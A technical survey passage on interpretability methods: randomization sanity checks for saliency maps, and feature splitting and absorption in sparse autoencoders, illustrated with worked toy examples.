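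"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" analyses a network with a single 3×3 filter to find where the edges in saliency maps come from. The filter slides over a greyscale image, a ReLU is applied at each position, and the output is the sum of the results. A smaller version has one row of pixels and a filter with the weights (2, −1), so the response at each position is twice the pixel minus its right-hand neighbour. For the row 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, the responses are 1, 1, −3, 5, 5, and the ReLU is off only at the step in brightness. The gradient for the second to fifth pixels is then 1, −1, 2, 1. It is 1 in both flat stretches, although one is five times as bright, and differs only at the step. The filter was not trained, so the edge comes from the sliding filter and the ReLU.

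This analysis does not explain why guided backpropagation failed and the plain gradient passed. Every ReLU in the small network feeds the output with a weight of +1, so the ReLUs receive no negative signal in the backward pass, and guided backpropagation gives the same result as the plain gradient. The two methods differ only when the weights above the ReLUs have mixed signs. Nie and colleagues covered that case, where the guided rule stops the filters from cancelling.

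### Multiplying by the input

Adebayo and colleagues found a different artifact in methods that multiply the gradient by the input. The simplest is gradient-times-input. Integrated gradients, a refinement, starts from a baseline, usually a black image, and brightens it step by step into the real one. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's change from the baseline. The scores add up to the change in the network's output from the baseline to the real image.

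*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* randomized Inception v3 from the top layers down and found that the bird in a photograph remained visible in both gradient-times-input and integrated-gradients maps after several blocks of layers were random. The rank correlation between the original and randomized maps also stayed high for absolute values, but for signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A three-pixel example shows how both can happen. Suppose the pixel values are (0, 9, 1), the trained model's gradient is (2, 1, −1) and the randomized model's gradient is (−1, −2, 3). Multiplying each gradient by the input gives (0, 9, −1) and (0, −18, 3). By absolute value, both maps rank the middle pixel highest and the black pixel lowest, as the image does, but their signed rankings are exactly reversed.

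This part of the finding had already caused a dispute. An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that random and trained networks produced visually and numerically similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped invent integrated gradients, defended the method in a note on that paper. They traced the result to the use of absolute values of the scores and to the black pixels of MNIST, which make up nearly 80% of a typical image. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network, and these shared zeros raise the rank correlation between maps. Two maps of absolute values that share zeros at half their pixels but are otherwise unrelated have a rank correlation above 0.8. If they share zeros at 80%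 of their pixels, the correlation is about 0.98.

Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels, and the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized. It did not drop further because the attributions are still multiplied by the input. When they multiplied the same images by pairs of random vectors, the average correlation was 0.424. When they kept the signs, the correlation went to zero. They said this does not show that integrated gradients is trustworthy, only that the earlier experiment had not shown it to be untrustworthy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* then reported the correlations both with and without signs.

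Both sides seem partly right, because integrated gradients scores depend on the weights, but the usual picture of them, which shows rescaled absolute values, mostly displays the input. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the maps, and that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

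Saliency maps from a trained model and a randomized one may agree only because both resemble the input, and comparing each map with the input will reveal this. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the forecasts of a weather model, computed integrated gradients for the trained model and five randomized copies, then compared the trained map with the random ones and both with the input. Integrated gradients gave stable results over 100 forecast targets, half chosen at random and half where the model's errors were largest. Gradient-times-input also did well.

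### The choice of task

A correct method can fail a randomization test if the images are too simple. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that the digit is the only object in an MNIST picture, so a correct map of a trained network will highlight it. A random network that preserves the shape of its input may produce a map that highlights the digit too. The two maps then agree even if the method faithfully reflects the weights. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may have the same problem. The task affects both the trained weights and the images used for the maps, so it confounds the comparison unless the researcher varies the task.

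They built tasks for which they knew the right map in advance. In one, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the network had to tell whether a digit was damaged. In another, a digit could appear with a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the added shape and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy. They also paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labeled each pair with only one of the two. A ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs.

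Guided backpropagation passed on all of these tasks. For the photograph pairs, its map for the fine-tuned network highlighted only the espresso, while its maps for a random network and an ordinary pretrained network highlighted both pictures. The plain gradient behaved the same way, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in the test to prefer either method.

A single task on which guided maps change is enough to refute the claim that they are independent of the model. The change also fits the loss of background that Nie and colleagues saw in the trained VGG-16. Fine-tuning had presumably taught the network to ignore the baboon. But the result is weaker evidence on whether guided maps can explain a class. Each network's task had only one relevant object, so a method that shows whatever the network responds to would do well on these tasks without distinguishing between classes. Yona and Greenfeld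 also judged the maps by looking at examples, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against.

Failing a randomization test shows that a method's maps hardly respond to the network's weights on the images tested. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) treats a failure only as a fact about a combination of method, network and task. Such a failure is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to debug a network on such images.

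The result of a randomization test can also depend on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without smoothing, on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored by eye how much the maps changed under full randomization. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and both versions of integrated gradients scored 5.

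Guided backpropagation scored well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network contains no ReLUs, so the method has nothing to modify and returns the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, the randomized network produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, and SSIM stayed high because the patterns resembled each other.

### Noise scores best

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from two tests that disagreed about guided backpropagation. It did badly in the randomization test but clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients in an occlusion test, which covers the regions that a map marks as most important and measures how fast the class score falls. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies, across 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks.

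The occlusion result is not conclusive either. Blurring hardly changes a patch that is already smooth, but it removes most of the detail from a patch full of edges. A method that redraws edges would therefore highlight the patches that blurring changes most, even if its map reflected nothing about the network. An edge detector might also have done well, but the comparison did not include one. Binder and colleagues themselves call occlusion an imperfect criterion, because the altered images are partly implausible and the result depends on how the patches are altered.

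Their objections to the randomization test do not depend on the occlusion result. One concerns SSIM. For windows A and B from two maps, with averages μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, the index is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If A and B are unrelated noise, σ_AB is about zero and the second fraction shrinks to almost nothing. The test rewards low similarity, so a random map gets nearly the best possible score. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues shows this as well, since two noise maps had an SSIM of about 0.0002. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so part of the plain gradient's success may come from being noisy.

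Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, measured how much noise contributes to the differences between methods. They averaged each method's maps over 50 slightly disturbed copies of the image before comparing the trained and randomized networks. This made the plain gradient look considerably worse and barely affected guided backpropagation. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods only shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. They present this as support for Binder and colleagues, and it is, but roughly nine tenths of the gap remained after the averaging, so noise does not seem to be the main reason the methods differ.

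### What survives in a half-random network

The other objection is that a network with random top layers still has much of its trained behaviour. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, and a faithful map will leave the lake blank before and after randomization. In networks with skip connections, signals also travel around the randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer in the last part of a ResNet-34, the network's class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should stay similar too.

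Large activations tend to keep their influence as well. Binder and colleagues compared a group of strongly active inputs to a unit with a group of weakly active ones, under random weights. If the groups are the same size and their activations differ by a factor of at least ten, the weak group contributes more than the strong group with a probability of at most about 3%, given that the strong group's total contribution is positive. Regions with high activations will therefore usually dominate the map, even when the layers above have random weights. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a method's maps at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

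This objection is much weaker against the verdict on guided backpropagation. The cascade ends with a fully random network, which has no trained lower layers left to preserve anything, and Adebayo and colleagues still saw no change. The objection applies more to methods whose maps change late in the cascade. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, found this pattern when it tested SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, on 40 pictures of apple leaves or fruit. The rank correlation with the original map was 0.75 with a random classifier layer and 0.81 with the next block random too, then fell to 0.32 when the blocks below were randomized too. With the whole network random, it was 0.26.

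*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map. But image structure remains when the whole network is random, and by then most of the similarity had gone. Binder and colleagues' account fits the numbers better, since the map seems to depend on trained lower layers that the first two steps did not randomize. Grad-CAM's correlation was only 0.39 after the first step, which suggests that Grad-CAM depends more on the classifier.

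Randomizing the whole network at once avoids this problem. Hedström and colleagues propose this, and they replace the similarity score with the relative rise in the map's complexity, measured as the entropy of a histogram of its values. They reason that a random network should give a less informative and therefore messier map. None of the ten methods they tested scored best on every network and dataset, and none reached the level of pure randomness. Their score may be misleading for guided backpropagation, though. The guided map of a random VGG-16 contains the background detail that training removes, so randomizing the network could raise the map's complexity even while making it a better copy of the photograph.

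### A pass as a weak requirement

A method can pass the tests because its maps are noisy, but it can also be designed to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient-times-input and LRP to use the gradients of all class scores and to zero out features deemed irrelevant. The modified methods passed, but the paper claims only that the quality of the maps "possibly" improved. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, accordingly calls the checks necessary but not sufficient.

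The test is still commonly used. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the test and its later variants as measures of fidelity to the model. Some recent papers use it with reservations. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, cites Binder and colleagues and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic. It randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that the maps from one method, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The test's known faults don't explain a value that high, so the layers that choose the class evidently had almost no influence on these maps.

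*Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM because it says similarity can stay deceptively high when parts of the forward pass survive top-down randomization. That reason is odd, because the paper's reported comparison randomizes every layer, and surviving structure would affect any similarity measure. SSIM's bias toward noise is a better reason, but Hedström and colleagues note that rank correlation has the same bias, and the paper still uses rank correlation, computed on absolute values.

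Whether a method passes a randomization test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a classifier for medical images, compared the classifier's built-in heatmaps before and after full randomization. The heatmaps would fail the test by cosine similarity, which was 0.963, but pass it by two other measures. The rank correlation between patches was negative, and the overlap between the most important tenth of patches was 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity tends to be high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (10, 11, 9) and (10, 9, 11) have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, although their most important patches differ.

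Guided backpropagation is still used in applied work despite its poor results in these tests. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) uses it to mark which parts of a heart recording influence a network's diagnosis of Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, a disorder of the heart's electrical conduction. The tests on photographs don't settle how well it works on heart recordings, since their results depend on the network and the data. But a map that follows the shape of the recording could highlight its sharp spikes whether or not the diagnosis depends on them. Drawing the same map for a randomized copy of the network would be an easy way to check.

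## Feature splitting as the dictionary grows

When researchers train sparse autoencoders of different widths on the same activations, one latent in a small dictionary often corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one, a pattern called feature splitting.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described feature splitting in 2023. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues recount one of the Anthropic team's examples in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). A latent in a small dictionary fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three latents covered the same text. One fired on the letters, one on the digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary characters.

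Another cluster grew around the word "the". The dictionary with 512 latents had one for "the" in mathematical prose, while the dictionary with 16,384 had several, including one for "the" in topology and abstract algebra and one for "the" in complex analysis. Related latents like these have similar decoder directions, both within one dictionary and across dictionaries of different widths.

Widening a dictionary can also add latents for things that the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues cite a later Anthropic study (Templeton and colleagues, 2024) in which a larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. The number of latents alone therefore does not show whether a wider dictionary contains new information, a finer division of old information, or both.

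### Finer structure in the model

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary might recover the network's true features. On this view, the network has many fine features with similar directions, and one latent in a small dictionary represents a group of them.

A small calculation shows how this could be right. Suppose a network represents base64 text by a direction with strength 1, and adds a component of strength 0.3 along one of three other directions, depending on whether the characters are letters, digits or encoded text. All four directions are orthogonal. If the dictionary has only one latent for base64, its best direction is the average of the three cases, which leaves a squared error of 0.06 in each case. Three latents, one per case, leave no error. The split then reveals real structure, because the network has three different vectors that the small dictionary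 averaged.

The sparsity penalty does not change this. If one latent fires on an activation x, and c is the length of x's projection onto the latent's direction, the lowest loss that the latent can reach is

loss = ‖x‖² − (c − λ/2)²

This loss falls as c grows, so a latent that points more closely at x gives a lower value at any λ small enough for the latent to fire.

The formula also implies that splitting does not help if the network represents a property as one direction with varying strength and nothing else, because a single latent already has the largest possible c on every input. Splitting needs some spread of the activations around the latent's direction. The favourable reading takes this spread to be finer features, but it could also be noise, the curvature of a single feature, or an unrelated feature that often occurs at the same time. The loss does not distinguish between these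 possibilities.

Even if the model has a hierarchy of features, the latents may not follow it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, use the example of a "math" latent that splits into "algebra" and "geometry", and argue that this kind of splitting is not robust.

### Two clusters and a thousand latents

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) showed that noise is enough to produce splitting. Its artificial data have 100 dimensions and two clusters. Each point is either μ, a vector of length 2, or −μ, with equal probability, plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every dimension. The clusters are far enough apart to tell which one a point came from more than 95% of the time.

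The obvious dictionary for these data has two latents, one along μ and one along −μ. When Makelov and colleagues trained an SAE with only two latents, it came close to this solution for penalty weights λ between 1 and 3. Both latents fired on almost every point when λ was lower, and often neither fired at all when it was higher.

They then compared this solution with a much wider dictionary, which they built by drawing 1,000 random points from the same distribution and making a latent from each. The encoder vector was the point scaled down, and the decoder direction was the point scaled to length one. Every latent had the same bias of about −2.35. Since the construction does not depend on a training set, its loss on a large sample estimates its loss with unlimited data, so overfitting cannot explain a good result.

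For each λ, they chose the best scale for the random dictionary and the best bias and encoder scale for the two-latent one. The random dictionary had a lower total loss at every λ tested, up to about 7. At that point, the two-latent dictionary fired on fewer than 2% of the points. The SAEs they trained with many latents also ended up with many active ones.

The size of the noise explains this result. The average squared length of a point is 104, of which μ contributes 4 and the noise contributes 100. The two ideal latents can reconstruct only the part of a point that lies along μ, so they miss the noise in the other 99 dimensions. A thousand random directions reconstruct some of that noise, and the loss weights errors in the noise and errors in the clusters equally.

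The random latents could easily look meaningful, even though the points each one fires on share only their cluster and a resemblance to one randomly drawn point. A rough calculation suggests that, at the largest encoder scale Makelov and colleagues tried, each latent fires on about 3% of the points in its own cluster and 0.4% of the points in the other. It would therefore look like a specific and fairly reliable detector for part of one cluster.

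Data like these disfavour the two-latent solution, because the noise has no sparse structure and makes up almost all of the variation. In a language model, much of what one latent leaves unexplained presumably belongs to other features, and a wide dictionary could use its latents for those. The toy model proves that the objective can cause splitting without any finer features, but not how often this happens.

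### A binary attribute in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues built the toy model to explain something they had seen in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the correct name, the repeated name, and the position attribute, which records whether the correct name came first or second at the start of the sentence.

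Earlier work had identified the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for this task. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its query is the vector that determines which tokens it draws from. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the queries of one head that copies names to the output. The position attribute has only two values, so one or two latents could represent it, but their SAEs repeatedly spread it over ten or more. Each of these latents fired on a small set of sentences with the same position value, and the sets hardly overlapped and had no clear meaning.

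The SAEs split some attributes while missing others. The same queries also contain both names, and removing either one changes the model's output by about the same amount. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 8,192 latents over a wide range of penalties, although about 500 directions are enough to describe the sentences. In the best runs, the SAEs had a matching latent for up to 85% of the names when the name was the right answer, but for only about 10% when it was the repeated name. The vectors for the repeated names are slightly shorter than those for the right answers. When Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the longer vectors from the activations, the SAEs found more of the repeated names.

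So a growing dictionary can add latents for trivial distinctions before it has covered all the ones that matter to the model. In this head, extra latents went to arbitrary subsets of the position attribute while most of the repeated names had no latent.

Makelov and colleagues were cautious about calling this a failure. They noted that the position attribute, though natural to a human, may not be part of the best sparse description of GPT-2 small's internal states. They also found that position latents from different random seeds and training sets resembled one another more than chance would predict, which suggests that overfitting is not the whole explanation. But this is fairly weak evidence that the divisions are real, because latents that all point roughly along the position direction would resemble one another more than chance would predict even if each run divided the sentences differently.

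### One circle and many latents

A single feature with no noise can also produce splitting if it is curved. Suppose a network represents a cyclic property, such as the time of day, as a point on a circle of radius 1. The angle is a single feature, although locating the point takes two coordinates. Let N latents point in evenly spaced directions around the circle, with one firing at a time. If a point is at an angle φ from the nearest latent, its projection onto that latent is cos φ and the error is sin φ. No point is more than π/N from its nearest latent, so the worst error is sin(π/N).

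| Latents on the circle | Worst error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.013 |

Each doubling of the dictionary cuts the average squared error to about a quarter. The error never reaches zero, so making the dictionary larger always reduces it further. By the loss formula above, a larger dictionary also lowers the loss when there is a sparsity penalty, because smaller angles mean larger projections.

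If two latents may fire at once, four latents pointing in both directions along the two axes can reconstruct the circle exactly, because every point on it is a sum of two neighbouring latents with non-negative weights. The L1 penalty still favours the finer division. The two weights add up to about 1.27 on average, while a single well-aligned latent has a weight of just under 1. For small λ, the loss is therefore about 1.27λ with four latents and about λ with a very fine division.

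With sixteen latents, a researcher who reads the examples that activate each one would find a latent for early morning, another for mid-morning, and so on. Each description would be accurate, and interventions on the latents might have sensible effects. But the network has no boundary between early and mid-morning. The dictionary's width determines where the boundaries fall, and they would move if the researcher trained a dictionary with 32 latents on the same circle.

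This use of latents can also crowd out real features. Suppose the circular feature is present on 10% of tokens, and another feature, with strength 1 and its own direction, is present on one token in 100,000. Ignoring the penalty, a latent for the rare feature lowers the average squared error per token by 0.00001. Going from 16 to 32 latents on the circle lowers it by about 0.00006 per added latent, so the dictionary does better by dividing the circle further. Going from 32 to 64 would lower it by only about 0.0000075 per added latent, so at that point a latent for the rare feature reduces the error more.

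How soon this point arrives depends on the shape of the feature. The gaps between N latents on a curve are proportional to 1/N, but on a k-dimensional surface they shrink only as 1/N^(1/k). Each doubling of N therefore divides the average squared error by 2^(2/k), which is four for a curve, two for a two-dimensional surface and about 1.26 for k = 6. With more dimensions, each doubling removes a smaller fraction of the error, but the reductions also shrink more slowly from one doubling to the next.

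### Curved features in language models

There is evidence that language models contain shapes of this kind. Leask and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Engels and colleagues that a cluster of GPT-2 latents together reconstructs the activations for weekday names as a cycle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for more examples in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote template sentences in which one concept varied, such as an age, a temperature, a day or a colour. They recorded the activations at layer 19 and projected them onto the few directions in which the activations varied most.

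The projections showed smooth curves and surfaces on which nearby points had similar meanings. The days formed a cycle, as in the earlier work, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface organised by hue and lightness. Bhalla and colleagues call these shapes manifolds, but admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has shown that real activations meet the mathematical definition.

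To test whether Llama uses these shapes, Bhalla and colleagues averaged the activations for each value, for example over all the "Wednesday" tokens. They then replaced an activation with points along a path from one average to the next. The probabilities of outputs that depend on the concept changed smoothly along this path. This is better evidence than the projections alone, because an arrangement that Llama did not use would not have affected its outputs.

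But a ring of weekdays could also come from seven separate one-dimensional features. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues arranged five independent features as a pentagon because five directions had to fit into two dimensions. Correlations could produce a more orderly ring, since a network may give neighbouring days similar directions if sentences about Tuesday resemble those about Monday and Wednesday. Bhalla and colleagues themselves start from work that traces the curved shapes to symmetries in the statistics of the training data. If the weekdays are separate features, seven weekday latents would describe the model correctly.

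The smooth outputs fit both accounts, because moving an activation from the Wednesday direction to the Thursday direction would gradually raise the probability of Thursday-related words whether or not the model has a circular variable. The outputs at the halfway point are more informative. If they suit an intermediate value, the feature is probably continuous, but if they mix the outputs for the two endpoints, there may be two features. A continuous feature is easier to test for with temperature than with days of the week, because intermediate temperatures exist and Llama can name them.

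Feature strength would also help distinguish separate features from a single circular one. Separate features can each be weak or strong, so their activations should fill rays that start at the centre, whereas a circular feature of fixed strength should leave the centre empty.

### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues also worked out when an SAE should describe a curved feature compactly. In their terms, an SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it, as the four axis latents do for the circle. In the alternative, which they call tiling, each latent covers one region of the manifold. Neuroscientists have long described brain cells similarly, with each cell responding to a limited range of a quantity and the population encoding its value.

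One of their theorems shows that an idealised sparse decoder captures a manifold if the manifold lies in a k-dimensional space, exactly k decoder directions span that space, every two directions in the dictionary overlap by less than 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error is low enough. For a circle, k is 2, so the overlap must stay below 1/3. A tiled circle easily breaks this condition, since two neighbours among eight evenly spaced latents have a cosine of 0.71. The theorem does not establish whether training will find such a dictionary, and it applies to an ideal decoder rather than the simple encoder of a real SAE.

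Once an SAE has more latents for a manifold than the manifold has dimensions, it doesn't have to use the same group everywhere and can assign different latents to different regions. The same step splits a latent when the SAE's width grows.

L0, the number of latents active on each input, matters as well as width. Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from known manifolds in a 128-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 512 latents on it, varying how many could be active at once. With few active latents, the SAE broke each manifold into pieces and assigned them to unrelated groups of latents. It captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. With many, it used redundant latents that were no longer specific to any region, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. They also use the term for the mixture of capture and tiling that they mostly found in SAEs on real activations.

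The same network can therefore appear to have a few coordinates, a row of narrow detectors or a set of overlapping ones, depending on the SAE's settings. Bhalla and colleagues take this as a reason to change how people read SAEs rather than to reject them. If the reconstruction is good, the latents together still capture the shape of the activations, even though no single latent shows it.

To find manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which latents fire together. Latents that jointly capture a manifold tend to fire on the same inputs, while latents that each cover a different part of it tend not to. They recorded only whether each latent was on or off, then fitted the Ising model from physics, which estimates how strongly each pair tends to fire together or apart after accounting for the other latents. On artificial data, the resulting groups matched the true manifolds, and decoding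 each group recovered its manifold's shape. On real activations, the method found some manifolds they already knew and some new ones. They still consider it unreliable because many latents respond to more than one thing. They also found that comparing the directions of latents, a common way of grouping them, is not always enough.

### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

Leask and colleagues tried to separate new information from finer divisions by moving latents between dictionaries, a method they call stitching. An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so a researcher can add a latent from a large SAE to a small one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplied something that the small SAE lacked. If it rises, the small SAE already represented the same information, and the sum now counts it twice.

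Leask et al. (2025) used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with the same sparsity penalty, and two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too long, so they classified the larger SAE's latents by decoder direction. They called a latent novel if its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE was below a threshold, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after checking which values best predicted how adding a latent to the smaller SAE would affect its reconstruction error.

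They then turned one SAE into the next larger one in two steps. First they added the novel latents one at a time, which raised L0. Next they replaced each group of similar latents in the small SAE with the corresponding group from the large one, which lowered L0 on average because the larger SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents. Both steps reduced reconstruction error on average.

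The novel latents show that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. Going from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 1,536, Leask and colleagues counted 657 novel latents, or 43% of the larger dictionary. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the small SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The small SAE's error was 31% higher than the large SAE's where this latent fired, and 21% higher elsewhere.

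Little splitting seems to have occurred in this step. Of the 1,536 latents, 879 were not novel, only 111 more than the 768 in the small SAE. If every small latent had a successor, about one seventh of the added latents divided existing features more finely, and the rest represented things the small SAE lacked. This supports the view that a wider dictionary captures new information, at least for small dictionaries. The gains shrank with width: the error fell by 18% in the first doubling but by only 6% in the last, from 49,152 to 98,304 latents. L0 stayed at 42 to 44 from a width of 3,072 upwards.

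Still, a novel latent need not represent a new feature. Suppose the small SAE covers the circle with three latents, spaced 120° apart, and the large one covers it with six. The three additional latents are 60° from the nearest latents in the small SAE, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 and they count as novel under the test. Adding them to the small SAE also lowers the error, from 0.87 to 0.5 for an input in the direction of a new latent.

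Going from four latents to eight gives the opposite result. Each new latent is 45° from its neighbours, with a cosine similarity of 0.71, just above the threshold. Adding it no longer lowers the error anywhere and raises it for most of the inputs on which it fires, so it counts as a reconstruction latent. The model has one circular feature in both cases. In this example, adding a latent helps when it is more than 45° from the nearest old one, which happens to be close to the threshold that Leask and colleagues chose for GPT-2.

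The label "novel" is accurate about the reconstruction, since the three-latent SAE did lose information about the angle. But it does not show that the small SAE missed a feature of the model. For "make sure", a missed feature seems the more likely explanation because even the closest latents are so distant. The other 656 would have to be examined more closely to know.

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which does not fit with one latent simply splitting into many. Leask and colleagues suspected that these latents combined several features, and trained another SAE on the decoder directions to test this. They concluded that no SAE width gives a unique and complete set of units that cannot be broken down further, and advised researchers to choose the width that suits the task.

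### Testing a split by intervention

Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one of the network's features into several latents. Splitting can even reduce reconstruction error, as in the circle example. To find out whether the model itself distinguishes between two split latents, a researcher would have to change one into the other inside the network and look at the effect on the output.

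Makelov and colleagues provide a good example of how to test edits made with a dictionary's latents. They took pairs of prompts that differed in only one attribute and replaced the activation from the first prompt with the activation from the second. The change in the output is the effect a perfect edit should have. They then tried to produce the same change by removing a few latents from the first activation and adding a few from the second. For comparison, they built a dictionary from labelled data, in which the direction for an attribute value is the average activation with that value minus the overall average. An edit with that dictionary removes one direction and adds another.

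The number of latents the edit needed varied a lot between tasks. When GPT-2 small had to continue a range of years with a later year, swapping two latents reproduced the effect of the full replacement in 90% of cases, against 38% with no edit. On the sentences about Mary and John, edits using SAEs trained on general text needed many more changes, and sometimes 32 were not enough. This could be because the SAE spread the attribute over many latents, but a poor reconstruction could have the same effect.

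The same method could test the base64 split. It would require pairs of texts that differ only in whether one character is a digit or a letter, and an output that ought to depend on that difference, such as the prediction of the next character. Swapping the "digit" latent for the "letter" latent should then change the output about as much as replacing the whole activation does. Since any change to an activation may alter the output, the test also needs a control edit of equal size that should have no effect. One suitable control would be to divide the base64 examples into random groups, take each group's average activation as a direction, and swap those directions instead. If the digit/letter split does no better than the random one, the latents are probably arbitrary pieces like those in the two-cluster data.

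If an intervention has no effect on one output, the model may still use the distinction elsewhere. Interventions can also affect too much. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested feature-extraction methods and found that they often recovered representations in separate parts of the activation space, yet changing one concept affected several unrelated ones. Two split latents may therefore fire on different inputs and point in different directions without giving separate control over the model. To check for this, a researcher would have to measure unrelated outputs as well as the intended one.

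Curved features make the test even harder. Bhalla and colleagues point out that changing a single latent can push an activation off the manifold, to values the network never produces by itself. A weak or strange effect might therefore reflect the edit rather than the split. Moving along the curve from one average activation to the next avoids this problem.

A successful swap would not prove that there are two features. On the circle, exchanging the early-morning latent for the mid-morning one should change the output because the model uses the angle, even though the boundary between them comes from the SAE. To check whether the model itself has a boundary there, the researcher could move the activation gradually from one latent's region to the other's and record the output at each step. If the output jumps at the SAE's boundary, the model may have two categories. A steady change would suggest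 a continuous feature, particularly if the SAE's boundary moves when the researcher trains a wider dictionary.

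## Feature absorption under a sparsity penalty

Feature absorption is harder to notice than feature splitting, where a researcher can usually find and name the latents that replace the original. In absorption, a general latent, such as one for words that start with S, keeps its general role but stops firing on certain words because a more specific latent already supplies its contribution there. Someone who reads the examples that activate the general latent most strongly will see only words starting with S and conclude that it detects them, because the list leaves out the words on which it doesn't fire.

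Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect, found both splitting and absorption in the Gemma Scope SAEs. In one SAE, one latent fired on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on those that start with an uppercase "L". This ordinary splitting does little harm, because the two latents together cover the property and the boundary between them is easy to state. With absorption, a latent might fire on words that start with S except *short* and some others, and those exceptions are harder to describe. Chanin and colleagues warn that such gaps make latents unreliable for detecting bias or deception, where a researcher needs to know that the latent fires on every case.

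### Why absorption lowers the penalty

Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which one feature (the child) occurs only when another (the parent) does. "Short" is a child of "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues proved that the sparsity penalty then rewards absorption. Let w₁ be the parent's direction and w₂ the child's, both of length one and at right angles, and let each feature have strength 1 whenever it is present. An activation x is then 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂. The SAE has two latents without biases, and a number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent the child's latent takes over:

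z₁ = ReLU((w₁ − δw₂) · x), with decoder column w₁

z₂ = ReLU(w₂ · x), with decoder column w₂ + δw₁

If only the parent is present, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the output is w₁. If both are present, z₁ = 1 − δ and z₂ = 1, and the output is

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, so only the penalty depends on it. If both features occur with probability p₁₁ and the parent alone with probability p₁₀, the average sum of the two latents is

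p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

With p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.15, this falls from 0.25 at δ = 0 to 0.20 at δ = 1, where the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child is present.

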